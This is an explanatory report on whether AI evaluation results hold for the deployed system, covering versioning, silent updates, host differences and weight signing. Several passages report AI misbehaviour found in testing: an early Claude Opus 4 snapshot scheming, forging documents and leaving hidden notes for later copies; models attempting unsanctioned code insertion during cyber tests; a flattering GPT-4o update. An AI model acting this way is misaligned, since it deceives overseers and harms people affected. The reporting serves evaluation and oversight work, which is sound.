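# Whether AI evaluation results still hold after an unobserved gap between testing and deployment

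## The tested system, the deployed system and the time between them

An AI evaluation measures one version of a model at one time. Other people rely on the result later, when they use a product that usually has the same name. The evaluator ordinarily cannot observe the model between the test and that later use, and the company that runs it can change almost anything about it during that time. The result may still hold afterward, or it may describe a system that is no longer available.

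The tested and deployed versions of a model can differ but share a name, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at attacking software. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026), a review of the public evidence by a research institute that tracks AI progress, found two versions. One came from an early internal checkpoint. The other, which was much stronger, went to participants in Anthropic's software-security programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, tested the early version. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the result as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" and dates the entry 8 May, a month after the participants received the stronger version.

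The two versions differed considerably. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put the April version roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The early version scored very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead. Meanwhile, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had published results under just the name "Mythos Preview", including a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises. In May it reported on a newer checkpoint. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Some commentators had concluded from early results that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. According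 to Epoch AI, they were describing an earlier version. The measurements may all have been accurate, but readers mistakenly applied one version's results to the other.

Outside testing normally leaves such gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many independent organisations test through the public interface or in a short window before launch, and that this window has rarely opened more than a few weeks ahead. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives a range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025. METR's standard evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so a developer that keeps training may well have a newer checkpoint before the results are ready.

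METR (2026) had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided what it described as the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, a label that suggests safeguards had been removed. METR reached both over the network and could see their answers but not the model files, so it had to take OpenAI's word that the checkpoint was final. Readers also need to know which version produced each number. Even a single report can mix versions. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it looked for broken test tasks by reading failed runs from an earlier checkpoint.

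### What can change under one name

The word "model" covers several things that can change separately. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The developer stores them in a file, which a server loads into memory to run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. The configuration is the weights plus everything the provider puts around them that shapes the answers a user receives.

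*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that in a hosted service, the provider's software assembles the configuration for each request as it arrives. Two people who type the same model name on different days or in different countries may therefore get different configurations. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into three layers. The table uses these layers and adds sampling settings, serving software and hardware from Ristea and Mavroudis's list.

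| Layer | What can change |
|---|---|
| Model | The weights themselves, through further training; through distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one; or through quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs more cheaply |
| System | The system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text); classifiers that screen requests and answers; the documents and tools the model can draw on; routing, the choice of which model or machine handles a request; the computation allowed per answer; the tokenizer, which cuts text into units; sampling settings, which control how random the answers are; serving software and hardware |
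| Surface | Differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other programs call the model; a switch to another model in the middle of a session |

A check on the weight file covers only the top row. Changing a classifier or a system prompt leaves the weights untouched but may still change how often the service refuses a dangerous request.

Version names are little help in checking whether the deployed model is the one that was tested. A snapshot identifier is a version name that the provider says always refers to one fixed model. An alias is a name that the provider may point to a newer version. A silent update is a change that affects behaviour and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date. An outsider would need a chain of custody, which is a checkable record that links the tested model to the served one. Abraham and Bucknall looked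 for such a chain at nine companies that serve their own models and found no complete one. Anthropic came closest, because it names a fixed snapshot as the one it evaluated, but an outsider has no public means of confirming that the API serves that snapshot. The study covers only what companies show in public, so a company with excellent internal records could still score zero.

### What a safety claim asserts

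Suppose an evaluator reports that a certain model refuses to help write malware. Ristea and Mavroudis split such a claim into two assertions. The substantive assertion is that the configuration the evaluator tested refused. The referential assertion is that the model's name still refers to that configuration wherever someone now wants to rely on the claim. The second assertion seldom needs attention in ordinary software. A public vulnerability record lists the affected versions of a program, and an auditor of a device's built-in software cites a hash of it, so anyone can check whether their own copy is the one in question. A hosted AI model's name isn't enough for users to confirm that they have the configuration that was tested.

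Their definitions make this exact. Let *i* be an identifier, such as a model name, and let *c* be an occasion of use: a date, a country, a type of account. A resolution *r* is whatever procedure leads from the identifier to a configuration. Then

*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s*

means that the name *i*, on occasion *c*, leads to configuration *s*. If it leads nowhere, the value is ⊥. Let *C* be the whole range of occasions on which somebody wants to rely on the claim. The reference is stable, written stable(*r*, *i*, *C*), if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. A claim about *i* is bound for use in *C* if

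stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥,

and otherwise it is unbound. An unbound claim may be perfectly true of the configuration that the evaluator tested. What is missing is any procedure by which a later party can get from the name back to that configuration.

For Mythos Preview, let *C* include both the early tests and the April release. The bare name referred to one configuration in the early tests and a stronger one at release, so any claim that used only the name was unbound. METR's longer label, "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", removes the ambiguity, but a later reader who cannot query that internal checkpoint gets ⊥ because the label refers to a system they cannot test.

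Whether a name is stable depends on the procedure used to look it up and the range of occasions considered, and people secure stability in different ways. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software, illustrates these. A branch name is meant to move as work advances. A tag is supposed to stay fixed, but a user can move or delete it. The identifier of a commit, which is one recorded state of the files, is a hash of the content, so it always refers to the same content. A provider's dated snapshot identifier is like a tag, because its stability depends on the provider keeping a promise not to change what it refers to.

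Ristea and Mavroudis call a reference unstable when the name leads to more than one "materially different" configuration, and they count any component that may materially affect the evaluated behaviour as part of the configuration. Whether a new batch of processors or a small software patch breaks the reference therefore depends on a prior judgement about what matters to the claim. Under a strict reading of the definition, almost no claim about a large hosted service would stay bound for long. A looser reading lets more claims survive, but somebody then has to show, with evidence beyond the name, that the differences are immaterial.

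If a later test of a system under the same name gives a different refusal rate, a researcher cannot tell whether the first result was wrong, the two methods differ, or the provider changed the system in between. An auditor has the same problem, and has to either test again on a fixed schedule or treat every use as possibly involving an untested system.

### Identity, equivalence and relevance

"Does the old result still hold?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

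Identity means that the deployed model is the one the evaluator tested. It can be judged for the weights alone or for the whole configuration, and the answers may differ. Equivalence means that the deployed system behaves the same as the tested system on what the evaluator tested, within an equivalence margin. This margin is the largest change in a result, fixed in advance, that would still count as no relevant change. Relevance means that the test conditions still represent the way people use the system.

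Ristea and Mavroudis treat a stable reference as a precondition for relying on a claim, which is too strict for some purposes. If a provider quantizes its model's weights, the deployed model is no longer identical to the tested one. But if a new run of the same tests shows refusal rates within the margin, a customer who cares about refusals can reasonably rely on the old figure. The new run supports earlier results only for the behaviours it covers. When the whole configuration is identical, every earlier result still applies, including results on properties that nobody thought to test again. Identical weights alone do not settle the other two rows of the table.

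An evaluation result may not apply to a deployed system even when the model hasn't changed. In August 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unsanctioned actions during cyber evaluations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. AISI said that the setup did not reflect commercial use, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The finding is informative about what the models will do when little restrains them, but a customer uses them with the filters on and in a different situation, even if the weights are identical.

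Test tasks can also differ from the tasks a system does once deployed. METR describes its test tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them, and it has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. This difference already exists on the day of the test, and it grows when people use the same model for something new.

### State and history

An evaluator who has lost sight of a model can often check whether the deployed weights are the ones tested without reconstructing the model's history, such as who had access, which servers held it and what each engineer did. Identity depends only on the state of the weight file at the test and at deployment. The evaluator can compare trustworthy hashes from those two moments. A hash is a short value that in practice no two different files share, so if the hashes match, the files are the same. Somebody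 may have copied the weights between data centres, or altered and then restored them, but this no longer bears on the test results.

A hash comparison is trustworthy only if the first hash comes from the file that produced the test answers and the later one from the file that serves users. An evaluator who can only send questions over a network can't compute either hash. Abraham and Bucknall single out Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, because it identifies each deployment by a content hash, which an evaluator can record at the test and compare later. That is the right kind of record, though the comparison still assumes that the host runs the version whose hash it displays. A match also covers only the two moments of measurement, and the provider can load another file at any other time.

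If nobody computed a hash at the time of the test, no later measurement can supply it. A hash computed in June describes the June file, and there is no March value to compare it with. A saved copy of the March weights would work instead, but the comparison would then depend on the copy's history, including who kept it and who could have replaced it. Saved answers from the test can support a finding of equivalence, but they are weaker evidence because two different files may answer the same few hundred questions alike. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting evaluations that includes a timeline from test to publication and whether the reported results came from a version other than the released one. This information would have spared readers much of the confusion over Mythos Preview, but it is only as reliable as the knowledge and honesty of whoever fills in the form.

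A record of what happened during the gap is still useful for other purposes. It can show that someone copied the weights, which is a serious security failure but leaves the system's state unchanged and so gives no reason to doubt the evaluation. And when two hashes differ, the evaluator can learn only from a record of the work whether an engineer retrained the model for a month or changed a single number.

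### Four sources of change

How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on who might have changed the system, and why.

Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine updates as the baseline case. Providers change weights, prompts, filters and software for maintenance or safety, to manage load, or to try a change on some users first. One example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flattering. OpenAI rolled it back within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout. The provider knows what it changed and usually has little reason to hide it, so dated version records and honest release notes can show much of what changed.

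An accident is a change that nobody intended, such as an engineer loading the wrong checkpoint or a filter failing to start. The provider may not know about it, so even a sincere assurance that nothing has changed is weak evidence. The remedy is software that compares the loaded file and settings with an approved list every time a server starts.

Tampering is done by an insider or intruder against the provider's wishes. That person may also be able to edit the logs, so the evidence has to be kept where they cannot reach it, either with another team or outside the company. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that giving outside testers deeper access to a model allows better evaluations but can also create more opportunities to tamper with it unless the developer adds safeguards.

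In a deliberate substitution, the provider serves a different system from the one it claims to serve. A hosting company might run a cheaper, quantized copy of a model under the full model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler case, in which a provider changes the configuration, tunes the new one to give the old answers to questions a checker is likely to ask, and may even maintain that it is still the same system. Even an unlimited number of queries may not establish whether such a provider has made a change, and the provider's own records cannot establish it either. The evidence has to come from something outside the provider's control, such as hardware that signs a statement of what it has loaded.

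A shift in a model's answers looks much the same from outside whichever of these caused it, so anyone relying on the result has to decide in advance which of them to guard against. A scientist repeating a published experiment can usually assume that the provider is not trying to deceive anyone, but a regulator can't assume this when its certificate is worth money to the provider. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore ask for stronger proof in audits than in ordinary research.

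## What has changed between test and use, and what the public record shows

Most of the documented changes between a test and later use came from ordinary product work. A company kept training a model, made it cheaper to run, tuned it for conversation or served it on another firm's machines, and someone later noticed that the results no longer matched. The cases below became public because a company admitted a difference or an outsider measured one, so they can't be used to estimate how often such changes happen. Several are detailed enough to show how large the difference was and which part of the system it affected.

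### Different weights under one name

In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company claimed that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems on which most rival models scored about 2%. OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025. TechRepublic reported that Epoch AI, which created and runs FrontierMath, tested the released model and got a score closer to 10%.

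The test had changed along with the model. A November 2024 version of FrontierMath had 180 problems and a February 2025 version had 290, according to Epoch AI's statement in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. A rough calculation suggests that the added problems alone do not account for the drop. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems gets 45 right. If it failed all 110 added problems, it would still score 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. This minimum assumes that Epoch AI kept all 180 original problems.

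A second test, which did not change, provides better evidence. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, publishes puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores for both versions of o3 on the same semi-private set of puzzles. The December version scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with the limit lifted. The released version scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium.

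OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different from the one tested in December. The earlier model handled only text, while the released one also accepted images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the earlier model on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released one directly on it. The released model also used less computation per answer. ARC Prize stated that every released setting was smaller than the version it had tested, so "low" in April did not mean the same as "low" in December. At the highest released setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the drop came from new weights and how much from reduced computation.

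Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a clearer case because Meta published the weights of the released model. In April 2025, Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Meta advertised the rating of 1417 in its press release, but disclosed in the fine print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that it had optimised for conversation and had not released (The Verge, *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, 2025). LMArena, which runs the site, responded that Meta should have made this clearer and changed its own rules.

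LMArena then entered the public version of Maverick in the same contest, which outsiders could not do for o3. It got the model from Hugging Face, a site that distributes model files. It also released more than 2,000 of the original head-to-head results, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. AiNews reported that the public version did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta's spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". A Meta vice-president attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to implementations that still needed stabilising, which would be a fault in the serving software, not the weights.

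Meta had also tested many versions before it chose one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena data, counted 27 private Meta variants in March 2025 and 10 from Google during the study period. This practice can inflate a score even if every variant is equally good. If 27 identical models each receive a rating with independent, normally distributed error, the highest rating will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. When a company publishes only the best result, part of that score is luck, which does not carry over to the product. BetaKit reported that LMArena disputed the study, listing what it called factual errors and saying that its policy on private testing had long been public. Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

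GPT-4o changed after release, while people were using it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline of the April 2025 update that made the chatbot flattering. A small number of users received the update in a trial before launch. OpenAI began the full rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Someone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT throughout those days could have used the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and then the old weights again.

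Reinforcement learning trains a model to give answers that score well on a set of reward signals, and the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had held flattery in check. Results from its automated tests generally looked good, and so did those from the trial with users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery and released the update.

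An outside evaluator who repeated a standard set of tests after that update might well have found nothing wrong, unless the tests included one for flattery. The release notes would not have been much help either. OpenAI did not announce the update prominently because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later conceded that its notes contained too little about them. By then it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

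Anthropic changed Claude Opus 4 between testing and release, aiming to make it safer. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot and found that it schemed and deceived more than any other leading model the group had studied. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that Apollo saw the model try to write self-spreading malicious programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that snapshot, even inside the company.

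Anthropic attributed the findings largely, but not entirely, to one flaw. The early snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, and Anthropic had not yet fixed this when Apollo tested it, according to passages of the system card (the safety report a company issues with a model) in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*. Apollo's result therefore applies to the snapshot. Concluding that the released model schemes less requires either a new test of that model or enough trust in Anthropic's account of the repair. Even a successful repair would not necessarily remove the behaviour that the flaw did not explain.

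### The same weights on different servers

When several companies serve the same published model weights, differences between their results must come from something other than the weights. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The researchers varied only the company that served the model and averaged four runs for each. Scores for GLM-4.6, one of the newer models, ranged from around 80% at Together and Fireworks to below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

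Chance does not produce a gap of that size. If a model's true score is 80%, the standard error of one run on 198 questions is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling temperatures (settings for the randomness of answers) on another model, the averages ran from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

However, the low scores do not show that any host had altered the weights. The researchers retried each failed request up to three times, then marked it as a wrong answer. Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived. Others returned empty or truncated answers, or enforced a shorter maximum length than they advertised. Fireworks scored around 80% through its own interface, but requests sent to it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, ran into rate limits and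 cut-off answers. OpenRouter also did not correctly pass the requested reasoning level for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to Amazon Bedrock, so the low, medium and high settings all performed alike.

Whether an empty answer should count as a failure depends on what the score is used to show. Counting it as one is fair when measuring quality of service, because a customer who receives nothing has been served poorly. The same score would mislead an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, because a faulty connection makes a capable model look harmless. Epoch AI counted empty answers as failures only to compare hosts. For its regular benchmark results, it tries to eliminate such errors before reporting a number.

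Hosts also served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. Epoch AI says that new releases usually have bugs that engineers fix over time. Serving software is therefore least reliable in the first weeks after a release, when evaluators most want results. A model can do better a few months later with the same weights, so an early finding that it cannot perform some dangerous task may become out of date.

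A changed result may come from the test set-up rather than the provider, so it helps to compare the two set-ups before blaming the provider. Many tests run a model as an agent, inside software called a scaffold that gives it tools and carries out its commands. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's result by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The interface also matters. MiniMax, a model developer, reported a 23-point difference on a simulated customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one that most hosts imitate. These gaps are as large as many that people attribute to a new model version.

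### Safeguards that differ by design

AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the filters against cyber misuse turned off. The results can help estimate what might happen if such filters failed, but they don't measure how often the public products refuse dangerous requests.

Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall point out that some of the card's dangerous-capability numbers are instead the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. The highest score may come from a version that no customer can use, but it can still support a cautious claim. If it is below a danger threshold, then every snapshot in the comparison scored below that threshold, whichever one Anthropic released. This does not apply to snapshots that Anthropic trained afterwards.

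Two companies can also put different safeguards around the same model. Microsoft applies a content filter by default to the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud, and OpenAI's own API does not include that filter. A refusal rate measured on one service is therefore poor evidence of the rate on the other, even if both run the same weights.

In late December 2025, news reports revealed that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed as the remedy. Without that information, a regulator cannot run the same requests on both versions to check whether the remedy worked.

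### What companies and evaluators disclose

For widely used services, the public evidence linking a test to a product is mostly model names, release notes and system cards. Abraham and Bucknall assessed this evidence with the Silent Updates Scorecard, a set of 29 questions about what outsiders can find out. They applied it to nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and used a shorter list for seven companies that host other developers' models. They drew on public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access.

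| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of how to select a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
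| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot available through the API | 1 of 9, in part |
| The exact snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A means of checking that the API serves the evaluated model | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies publish substantial safety results, but outsiders lack the information to connect those results to the product. Release notes have a similar weakness, because companies record launches and price changes much more consistently than changes in an existing model's behaviour.

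The zeros in the table deserve more confidence than the intermediate counts because, whenever every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched current and archived documentation for a counterexample. One person did the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the companies again, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. The paper also gives conflicting counts of the companies that document behaviour changes by version, with four in the text and three in the coded result beside it.

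A company's total score is a poor guide to whether its evaluations still apply. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points against an average of 16.4 and a low of 8 for Meta, but its GPT-5 safety report does not identify which snapshot the company tested. The report gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main without linking those names to the dated snapshots in the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An auditor who finds a different refusal rate through the API therefore cannot rule out that OpenAI tested another snapshot.

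Anthropic earned the table's partial point because its evaluations can cite the fixed identifiers it has documented since the Claude 4.6 generation. A weakness remains because the provider itself fills in the model name in each API response. Even a precise name is only the provider's claim about which weights were used, and it does not identify the system prompt or the filters.

Published results can also change. After publishing its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic corrected the card's figures for a coding evaluation. It had already published the right figures in August 2025, in an addendum about Claude Opus 4.1. A reader with an old copy of the card could mistake the correction for a change in the model. Evaluators who cite a result should record both the document's edition and the model's version.

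Terms of service may stop outsiders from repeating a test. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms. Only Cohere does so expressly. The other five prohibit using the service to develop competing products, and the researchers reason that a company could stretch such a clause to cover benchmarking. They cite a case from July 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind and press reports named benchmarking among the concerns. Because that dispute was between direct competitors, it is weaker evidence that a company would act against a university or a public auditor, though the wording may still discourage them from trying.

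Evaluators who work with a company before release avoid some of these obstacles but depend on the access the company grants. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to test the Astra model before its public release. It received four and narrowed its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations. The standard states that independent work often needs at least 20 business days.

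If a company shares a model only in the last days before launch, it has little time to change the model, so the evaluator is more likely to see the version that customers will use. But the evaluator also has less time to find anything. Earlier access allows a thorough test, but the company may then retrain the model, as happened with Claude Opus 4. Testing an early version at length and then briefly repeating the tests on the final one would reduce both problems, provided the evaluator could confirm which version was final.

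Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what their reports include, so a report may not identify the exact checkpoint tested. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. If Anthropic allowed it, they could see which checkpoint the company deploys. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to promote its products, so outsiders have reason to want the underlying evidence as well as the evaluators' assurance.

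### Aliases and snapshots in practice

Some model names are meant to point to different models over time, and the provider announces this in advance. DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall traced ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. According to Google's Vertex AI documentation, an alias always points to the latest stable Gemini model. Groq, a hosting company, automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

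These aliases let developers get improvements without rewriting their programs. But if an evaluator records only the alias, it no longer identifies the tested version after the next update. A later reader can work out the version from the test date if the provider keeps a dated list of what each alias referred to, but only two of the nine companies publish a central list that links aliases to snapshots. Recording the snapshot identifier during the test is safer because it does not depend on the provider keeping a history.

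A snapshot identifier is useful only while a provider still serves that snapshot. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Cohere withdrew one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock's retirement date for it was eleven months later. An evaluator who misses the original deadline may therefore be able to repeat a test through another host. But the repeat test would use that host's filters and serving software, so a different result would not show whether the original service had changed.

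Hosts may also store the same weights at different precision. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed four-bit format. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent disclosure from the other six hosts, including Groq, which serves the same model. A customer who relies on a test run on one of these two services cannot tell from the model's name whether the other stores it at a different precision. The researchers take Together AI's disclosure as evidence that other hosts could publish the same information.

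### OpenAI's fingerprint field

Some OpenAI API responses include a field called system_fingerprint, a more detailed identifier than a dated snapshot. OpenAI says it identifies the backend configuration that handled the request, and advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system had changed. If the field worked as a fixed label, an evaluator could record its value during a test and check for the same value later.

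Ristea and Mavroudis checked whether the values stay the same. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 values, 11,600 under each of six model names. They sent requests in batches of 100, always with the same prompt, account, location and settings. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers as repeatable as the service allows. Any differences between the values therefore had to come from OpenAI's side.

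| Model name | Distinct values | Share of the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 223 | 7.2% |

Even the dated snapshots produced dozens of values. Suppose an evaluator notes the value from one request, and a colleague compares it with the value from another, with both requests drawn at random from the two months. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … are the shares of the different values, the two match with probability

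*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …,

which cannot exceed the largest share. For gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the steadiest name in the study, the colleague would see a match at most 18.8% of the time. A mismatch is the normal outcome, so it cannot serve as an alarm.

A new value does not show that OpenAI changed the weights. The field is supposed to reflect the whole backend, and a large service may spread its requests over groups of machines with different hardware or software versions, so the value could differ between requests even if every machine runs the same weights. The study counted the values but did not compare the answers that came with them, so it does not show whether behaviour changed either. OpenAI has not published exactly what the field covers, so an outsider cannot tell a routine software update from a new model.

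Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field cannot serve as a stable reference, and their data support this. The data are much weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise to keep dated snapshots fixed. The researchers define an unstable reference as one that involves a material difference between configurations, and a different string of characters does not establish such a difference without evidence that the answers changed too.

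The values do carry some information about the model. The alias gpt-4o and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 values, 94% of those that appeared under the snapshot. According to OpenAI's documentation, the alias pointed to that snapshot at the time, which fits this overlap. The alias gpt-4.1 shared 156 values with its own dated snapshot. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no values with any other model name. An outsider who collected enough responses could therefore have used the field to check which snapshot an alias pointed to, even though a single value was almost useless.

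That check is becoming harder to perform because OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API. Even while the field remains available, a matching value doesn't prove that two systems are the same, because OpenAI generates the value and decides when it changes. A provider could replace the weights and keep the old value, and users couldn't detect the change from the response.

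## Checking the weight file with hashes, signatures and rebuilds

Anyone with a weight file can compute its hash and get the same value, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with the company's fingerprints. Matching hashes are therefore strong evidence that a stored copy contains the weights an evaluator tested. However, they don't show that the program answering users loaded that copy. Hashes also stop being useful if somebody quantizes the weights after the test, because the new file has a different hash even if the quantization was done honestly.

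### Hashing and signing a model

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the tokenizer and various settings. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard format for checking them as a unit. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published it in June 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. A publisher and a user follow these steps:

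1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, or of every block of a large file.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. The publisher signs the whole manifest with a private key. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.
4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, a set of open-source signing services, the software also records the signature in a public append-only log. Anyone can read this log and add entries, but nobody is supposed to be able to change or remove old ones.
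5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature and the log entry, hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed manifest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing and verification on one of IBM's Granite models. The signed model passed the check. Red Hat then deleted one settings file, leaving the weights unchanged, and the check failed.

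Signing the manifest once is stronger than signing each file separately, because that signature covers the exact combination of files. Red Hat points out that with separate signatures, users could mix signed files from different versions, such as new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid.

A Merkle tree is another way to combine hashes. The software hashes each block, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single value remains, called the root. For four blocks *b*₁ to *b*₄, with *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end,

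root = *H*( *H*( *H*(*b*₁) ‖ *H*(*b*₂) ) ‖ *H*( *H*(*b*₃) ‖ *H*(*b*₄) ) ).

A change to any block changes the root. The tree also allows a short proof that one block belongs to the set. Someone who has *b*₁ and the root needs only *H*(*b*₂) and the combined hash of the other pair to recompute the root and check that it matches. Doubling the number of blocks adds one hash to the proof, which is why large public logs use this structure.

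### Who holds which key

A publisher creates a digital signature with a private key, which it keeps to itself, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It gives users a certificate, a file that contains the public key and identifies its owner.

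NVIDIA tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from its own servers. An intruder who controlled those servers could replace all three, and the check would still succeed. Users are better protected if they got the certificate earlier or from another source.

Sigstore avoids long-term signing keys. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and their software creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that account. The software signs the manifest and discards the private key, which Sigstore never receives. Users later check which account signed the manifest. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, lists the IBM account that users of its models should look for, though IBM still describes the feature as experimental.

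The publisher no longer has to protect a key for years, but users now depend on other people's keys and accounts. The table follows Sigstore's *Threat Model* and adds a row for publishers that sign with their own key.

| Key or login | Who should hold it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term private key, if the publisher uses one | The publisher | Sign an altered model in the publisher's name |
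| Login to the signing account, under Sigstore | The publisher's staff or release software | Sign an altered model in the publisher's name |
| Certificate authority's key | Sigstore | Issue certificates in anyone's name |
| Log's key | Sigstore | Change the dates of signatures or deny that valid ones exist |
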